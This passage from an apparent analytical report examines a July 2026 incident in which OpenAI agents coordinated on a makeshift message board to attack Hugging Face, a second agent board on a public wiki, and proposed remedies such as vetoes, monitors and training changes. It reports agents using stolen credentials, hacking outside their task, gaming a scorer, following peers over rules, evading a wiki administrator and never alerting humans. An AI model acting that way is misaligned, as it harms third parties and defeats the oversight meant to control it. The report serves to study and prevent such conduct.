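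Participation rose quickly on 11 July, after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server and another reproduced the result. Before this, about 20% of agents on the board were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

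Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The transcripts included the reasoning that the agents wrote before they acted. The AI agents could tag each transcript with several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
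| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever might be there | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Get the target software to restart | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

The researchers had no time to check these tags closely, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. If the tags are roughly right, though, most of the agents joined because they hoped Hugging Face would help them pass, not because a coordinator had told them to. Many had no clear idea how it would help.

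OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues consider information about the scorer more important. When their AI agents chose a main motive for each joiner, the agents chose information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. These motives overlap, since a record of another attempt might both contain a solution and show how the scorer had judged it.

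Many agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This agent treated its peers' behaviour as a reason to set aside its own objection.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

The agents shared most discoveries freely, even when this did not help with their own tasks. A few made explicit trades, such as offering to watch a peer's software if the peer did the same for them. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

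Some agents even ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little computing budget left. In one early case, an agent agreed to test a way of forcing a restart and promised to report back, but never did. Within ten minutes, the other agents were warning against repeating the experiment.

Some volunteers had more to lose. One still had a very large budget but thought it was already disqualified. After others urged it to give up its run, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run. A peer told it that it had no chance of scoring anyway, and that the information would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent cited fairness and decided to keep its promise.

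Recruiters looked for agents that thought they had already failed because those agents had less to lose. Suppose an experiment would end the volunteer's run but raise each of 100 peers' chances of passing by one percentage point, for an expected gain of one extra pass. A volunteer that thinks it has a 50% chance of passing should agree only if it values a peer's success at least half as much as its own. If it thinks its chance is 2%, valuing a peer's success one-fiftieth as much is enough.

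But the volunteers' chances of passing were much better than they thought. An agent that considered itself poisoned could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the group's mistake about the scorer made a large sacrifice seem negligible.

Not every agent was willing. The agent that first suggested leaving a reporting program behind deleted its own just before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

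### One refusal, one veto and no alarm

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused outright to take part in the attack after realising that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. A second agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of ethical concerns, but kept using the credentials it had obtained.

In another case, an agent that had gained access to someone's e-mail credentials considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It first asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, so the first agent did not send the e-mail. The agent that issued the veto had not objected to breaking into the company's systems, and had itself found the Hugging Face logins and the first way to read the company's files.

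The investigators found no agent that alerted a human. They searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a person, but didn't look for a way. Some agents reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. The search may have missed a few cases, but agents clearly rarely considered alerting a human, even though they often recognised they were breaking the rules.

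### Was this a goal that no member would choose?

In the website vote, all three agents opposed the launch that their group approved. On the message board, by contrast, nearly all the agents that joined the attack had their own reasons for joining. Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, and they often found it through that search.

Individual agents had also misused Hugging Face accounts before July. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that couldn't find a file during training on 13 May. It reasoned that the file might have come from Hugging Face and used a stranger's exposed login to look for it there. So at least one agent did something similar on a small scale without a large group urging it on.

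The board changed how the agents acted on that willingness by giving them discoveries they could not have made alone and other agents to delegate to. An agent whose only assignment was to exploit one program might now spend days coordinating hundreds of others, or end its own run to collect information for them. One agent wrote that its task had been to exploit a program but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, one of which is agents adopting goals from one another.

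Nobody knows how many of the 700 attackers would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The investigators' main set of transcripts covers only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were just 6% of them, and many had found it because they were already looking for a way around their task. More than 90% of the agents established on the board joined the attack, but that doesn't show what a typical agent would have done there. A proper test would run the same model on the same tasks, with and without a board.

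It does help to describe the group as having a goal. The search for a way to fool the scorer continued after the founder handed over its work, and the agents replaced owners that stopped responding and tried other methods when one gave them trouble. An observer who knew only the agents' assigned tasks would not have expected this. But the group depended on its leading members. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because of an outside process, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The attack had largely faded by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

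Unlike termites building a mound, these agents knew about the project and wrote about it. Anyone who read almost any one of their transcripts in full would have had a good chance of discovering it. The best explanation therefore seems to be that the goal spread from agent to agent and extended something many of them already wanted. The incident is not good evidence that a group can pursue a goal that all its members oppose.

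### What the investigators could see

OpenAI decided which dates and questions the outside investigation would cover. Wijk and colleagues mostly examined the week from 7 to 13 July. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what happened from 13 to 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's systems. They also could not test the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use it either.

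The investigators' access improved during the work. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in total. The first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the agent activity related to the attack. OpenAI later provided a much larger set, and the investigators estimate that they ended up with slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. They had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, although they saw no sign of redaction.

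The investigators could not read so much material themselves, so they relied on AI agents, mostly based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that the resulting accounts may be too charitable, or may make the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They noticed no lies by GPT-5.6 Sol, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

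Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the investigators depended on its goodwill for access to future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI cut nothing important to them.

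These limits matter most for the claims about motives, which rest more heavily on AI agents' reading of the transcripts, and for the causes in training, which remain largely OpenAI's own explanation. The messages themselves support the existence of the board, its approximate size and the rules agents used there.

### A second board on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on public websites. Most were on an old German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

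These agents had to answer a series of timed questions by searching the web. They were meant only to read web pages, but they found a way to write on the wiki. Their first posts, on 24 May, were mainly lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, when they began writing to one another directly to ask for answers and share ways around their restrictions. One agent noticed that the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

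The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. Internet addresses associated with OpenAI had first visited the wiki on 21 June, so Von Arx and colleagues suspect that the company found the posts and intervened. The researchers could not see the agents' private reasoning, so it is harder to tell why the agents cooperated.

They think these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. If so, agents with a different kind of task also turned a shared place into a message board and used it to cheat, which makes the July board look less like a one-off event. But if both groups came from OpenAI, they may have had similar training, so we can't tell from these two cases how often agents from other developers would do the same.

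## What helps keep a group's goal in line with what its members and users want?

The three website agents all want to hold back a version of the site, but they launch it because they vote only on whether it is finished, secure and affordable, not on whether to launch it. A different voting rule would prevent this, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants joined for their own reasons. Designers therefore also need to change how agents deliberate, what their training rewards and which tests a group must pass.

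### Ways out of the theorem

List and Pettit's theorem says that no aggregation rule can have all four of the properties they asked for. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, also consider what a group gains by giving one of them up. These are the results for the website agents:

| Rule | Decision | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote only on the launch | Don't launch | The group has no agreed reason |
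| Vote on the conditions and accept what follows | Launch | The group overrules all its members |
| Require a large supermajority for every claim | Don't launch, and take no view on the conditions | A small minority can block any decision |
| Let one agent settle contradictions | Don't launch | That agent's mistakes become the group's |

Voting only on the launch follows the agents' wishes, but the developers can't learn what to repair from the result, because for each condition, a majority thinks it holds. It can also lead to the worse decision, because a launch that all three agents oppose may still be justified if they judge the separate conditions well.

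The rule that gives priority to the conditions caused the original problem. It still suits groups that must justify their decisions, and List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, considers rules of this kind arguably the most compelling way out. But they give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. In one version, the group votes on the claims in sequence and ignores the majority on any claim that earlier decisions already settle. Suppose the website agents start with the launch and reject it. They then accept that the site is finished and secure, so they must conclude that it is unaffordable, although two of the three think it is affordable. If they voted on affordability before security, the official reason for rejecting the launch would be poor security.

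A large enough supermajority requirement prevents contradictions. The website group contradicts itself if it accepts all four of these claims: the site is finished, it is secure, it is affordable, and it should not launch. If a claim needs more than three quarters of the votes, fewer than a quarter of the agents reject each accepted claim. The dissenters on the four claims therefore can't include every agent, so at least one agent would have to accept all four, which no consistent agent does. In general, if the largest such contradiction involves *k* claims, the threshold must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*.

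Two votes out of three fall short of the three-quarters threshold, so the website agents need unanimity. They all agree not to launch, and the group suspends judgment on the conditions. With ten agents and ten conditions, the threshold is 10/11, which a vote of nine to one narrowly misses.

A group that can suspend judgment risks stalemate. This does little harm when doing nothing is safe, as with a delayed launch, but it could be dangerous if the group had to agree to stop something already running. Being able to suspend judgment also gives the group less freedom in choosing a decision rule than it seems to. List explains that if a group must still accept whatever follows from its accepted claims, the theorem's other conditions generally leave only rules under which a fixed set of members must all agree before the group accepts a claim. If the rule treats all members alike, that set is the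 whole group.

Discussion can sometimes make a new rule unnecessary. Majority votes are consistent if an odd number of agents can stand in a line so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The website agents can't do this because each is alone in rejecting one condition and would have to stand at an end of the line, but a line has only two ends. If agent C came to share A's view that the site is unfinished, the majority would reject that condition and the contradiction would disappear, though C might have been right before the discussion.

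### Who chooses the rule?

Someone has to choose among these rules, and a language model may do so without telling its users. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked three models to recommend one of five options to two users. In one case, these were the users' ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First user** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
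| **Second user** | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| **Lower of the two** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but it leaves the first user with a 1. Option D has the best result for the less satisfied user. Du's main comparison used 1,200 cases in which choosing the highest total and choosing the best result for the less satisfied user favour different options. Half the cases used random ratings and half used real people's film ratings.

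When the request didn't mention how to combine the ratings, the models chose an option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user asked to be consulted about the trade-off, the models almost never chose, and instead explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to decide. When the user left the choice of method to the models, they always recommended an option.

The models then disagreed about what to recommend. In the example above, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose D. Across the random ratings, the share of choices that matched the highest total ranged from 53% for Claude to 81% for Qwen. The models could apply the rules, and did so correctly in all 1,500 trials in which Du specified one. Repeating an identical request changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20% for Claude.

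One sentence from the user was therefore enough to return the decision to people, but it led to extra questions. When the users had different favourites but both rules selected the same option, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended an option only 1% of the time. That may be too cautious, although a third rule could have selected something else. The audit covered one model advising two people in a single exchange, and it treated their numerical ratings as comparable. An orchestrator that combines the wishes of several users or agents faces the same choice with less tidy information.

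### Independent answers, dissent and checkable promises

To prevent cascades, a designer can collect every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, voting on these answers did at least as well on average as debate and used less computation. But when each agent holds different facts, most of the first answers may be wrong. The agents should then submit their facts along with their answers, as in the forced disclosure that worked well on HiddenBench.

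Appointing a dissenter is less reliable. On HiddenBench, it helped groups of GPT-4.1 agents but badly hurt the performance of groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. A likely reason is that a dissenter who objects regardless of the evidence gives the others no information. Asking each agent for the best argument against the leading option avoids this problem, because a weak argument is then some evidence that the option is good. The other agents must also be required to respond to objections. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues studied, some agents objected on ethical grounds, and the other agents stopped writing to them.

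Checkable commitments address broken promises, which were the main cause of about a third of the CooperBench failures that the researchers read closely. An agent could promise that a named function will reject negative numbers, instead of promising to "validate the input", and give its partner a test to run on a shared copy of the code. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Pairs in CooperBench that planned early and named exact lines had fewer merge conflicts, and Carlini's compiler team relied on shared tests and a public record of claimed tasks, but neither result isolates the effect of checking. Tests also take time to write and run, and they cover only what the agents can measure, so a consultancy can't easily write one that shows whether its proposal is fair.

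### A veto and a route to a human

A veto lets one member stop a step that the others accept. It worked at least once in July 2026, when an agent dropped a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner after a peer objected. But approval from peers is not enough. OpenAI describes an agent in the same group that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its task didn't cover this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither had any authority over Hugging Face's computers.

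Refusing to take part doesn't stop a group either. OpenAI quotes agents that called the hacking unethical and left the board, while hundreds of others carried on.

A reviewer outside the group can have the authority to stop risky actions. OpenAI's programming tool Codex has an optional mode in which a second model examines actions that need special permissions, then blocks a risky one or asks the user to confirm it. This reviewer was not active during the July runs, but according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, preliminary experiments suggest that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs tested.

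OpenAI has also changed how its staff respond to alarms. In June, staff who looked into a warning advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new procedure, monitors read agents' reasoning and page researchers and security engineers about severe cases. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This requires staff to be on call around the clock and causes some needless interruptions to research.

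OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This test favours the monitoring, because OpenAI improved its methods after studying the incident. Thirty minutes is also a long time for a group of agents. In the July board's first three hours, agents posted an average of almost 200 messages every half hour. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

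### Changing what training rewards

Besides other-play, another way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners is to reward it for cooperating with many different partners during training. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues trained a varied set of agents on the kitchen game Overcooked. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them, including unskilled copies saved early in their training. The new agent cooperated better with people than agents trained by self-play did. The method requires training a population of agents to produce one, and even a varied population may not include the kind of partner the agent later meets.

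The value of agents' willingness to cooperate also depends on the project. The July agents cooperated readily with strangers, which OpenAI attributes to their training in delegation. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were meant to keep separate, rose sharply. OpenAI could stop training its models to delegate, but this would make them less useful.

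OpenAI announced more selective changes in August 2026. It is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) summarises as instructions from other agents outside sanctioned channels. Other environments teach agents to stay within their original task even if they find exposed passwords or other agents try to persuade them otherwise. OpenAI is also making wider use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping safely.

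These were plans, so their effect on groups was still unknown. The nearest evidence comes from IH-Challenge, a dataset that OpenAI had released that March. It trains models to prioritize instructions from the system, developers, users and tools, in that order. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* reports that, by OpenAI's account, a model trained this way resisted malicious instructions hidden in tool results much better and kept most of its general abilities. OpenAI designed the tasks to avoid a known side effect, in which models learn to play it safe by refusing harmless requests. A note in a shared folder would reach an agent as a tool result, so the same training might help against a message like "GO".

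Distrust of peers' instructions would help less against what drew most agents into the July attack. Most seem to have joined to learn about the scorer, and far fewer because a peer had given them work. The false belief that the scorer would reject calculated flags spread as a report, not an instruction, so an agent could distrust every instruction on the board and still act on that belief. Rewarding agents for stopping safely is a more direct remedy, because an agent that reported its task as impossible would have had no reason to keep looking for a way past the scorer.

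### Testing the group as a whole

A group test compares how a group behaves with how the same model behaves alone on the same task. It also varies features that a single-agent test lacks, such as the number of members, which facts each member has and which opinion has the most support at the start.

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) proposed one such framework in *MAEBE*. They asked single models and groups about their moral preferences, including whether it is right to harm some people to benefit others. Answers from both changed considerably when the researchers reframed the questions, so part of any difference between a model and a group may come from the wording. Still, the single models' answers did not directly predict those of the groups. Agents moved toward their peers' answers even when a supervisor guided the discussion, which suggests that adding a supervisor doesn't remove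 peer pressure. These tests measured stated preferences, not actions.

Later studies show that a thorough test would have to vary the group's size (Flint and colleagues), its starting opinions (De Marzo and colleagues) and its agents' instructions. In the study of consultancies and software teams, the instructions contributed more to the unethical results than the organisational structure did.

Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work. Five group sizes, four starting positions and three sets of instructions make 60 conditions, and each needs repeated runs. Flint and colleagues reduced this work by simulating groups from the measured responses of single agents. This is practical when an agent chooses between two words and remembers five games, but not when it can write any program or message.

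After July, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, models with the instructions and software that customers normally use made such attacks less than 1% as often as models in the simpler research set-up. That is a large reduction from a fairly easy change. But the test measures a model's tendency to begin an attack, so it doesn't show what agents with those instructions would do after hundreds of peers had begun one.

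METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the researchers would check whether copies of a model colluded and whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes. They would need to run the models involved and search the training data, and ideally test the effect of removing parts of it. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The outside investigators of the July attack had much less time and access.

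### How much should agents trust one another?

Some of these remedies conflict. Agents in CooperBench often ignored what their partners had clearly told them, while the July agents believed and followed one another too easily. Training agents to be more suspicious could prevent another attack but also make them worse at writing software together.

Agents can help by requiring more certainty before acting on a message when a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a peer says that a file has moved, and acting on the message would save an hour if it is true and waste an hour if it is false. An agent should act if it is more than 50% sure. If the peer says that the agent may use a stranger's password, which would also save an hour but do 100 hours' worth of damage if the peer is wrong, the agent should be more than 99% sure before using it. The agent could reasonably accept the first message and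 ask a human about the second. But this rule would not have corrected the belief about the scorer, which looked harmless each time an agent repeated it.

Researchers disagree about what else would help. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat coordination as a layer of a system's architecture, which a designer can specify separately from the agents' abilities. Telling agents to share everything worked much less well than a procedure that forced them to, which is good evidence for this approach. Khatua and colleagues instead call for agents with better social intelligence that can understand their partners and keep their agreements. One result supports that view. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between teams and single agents in two of three settings where Opus 4.1 had shown one.

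Neither approach has been enough alone. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they got around the barriers and built their own structure of owners, holds and vetoes, which mostly served the wrong project. GPT-5 mini's results in Cat & Dog showed that more reasoning doesn't reliably help either. OpenAI plans to combine stricter isolation with new training. A verified channel can show an agent who sent a message and what the sender may authorise, but the agent still has to judge whether a sincere report is true.
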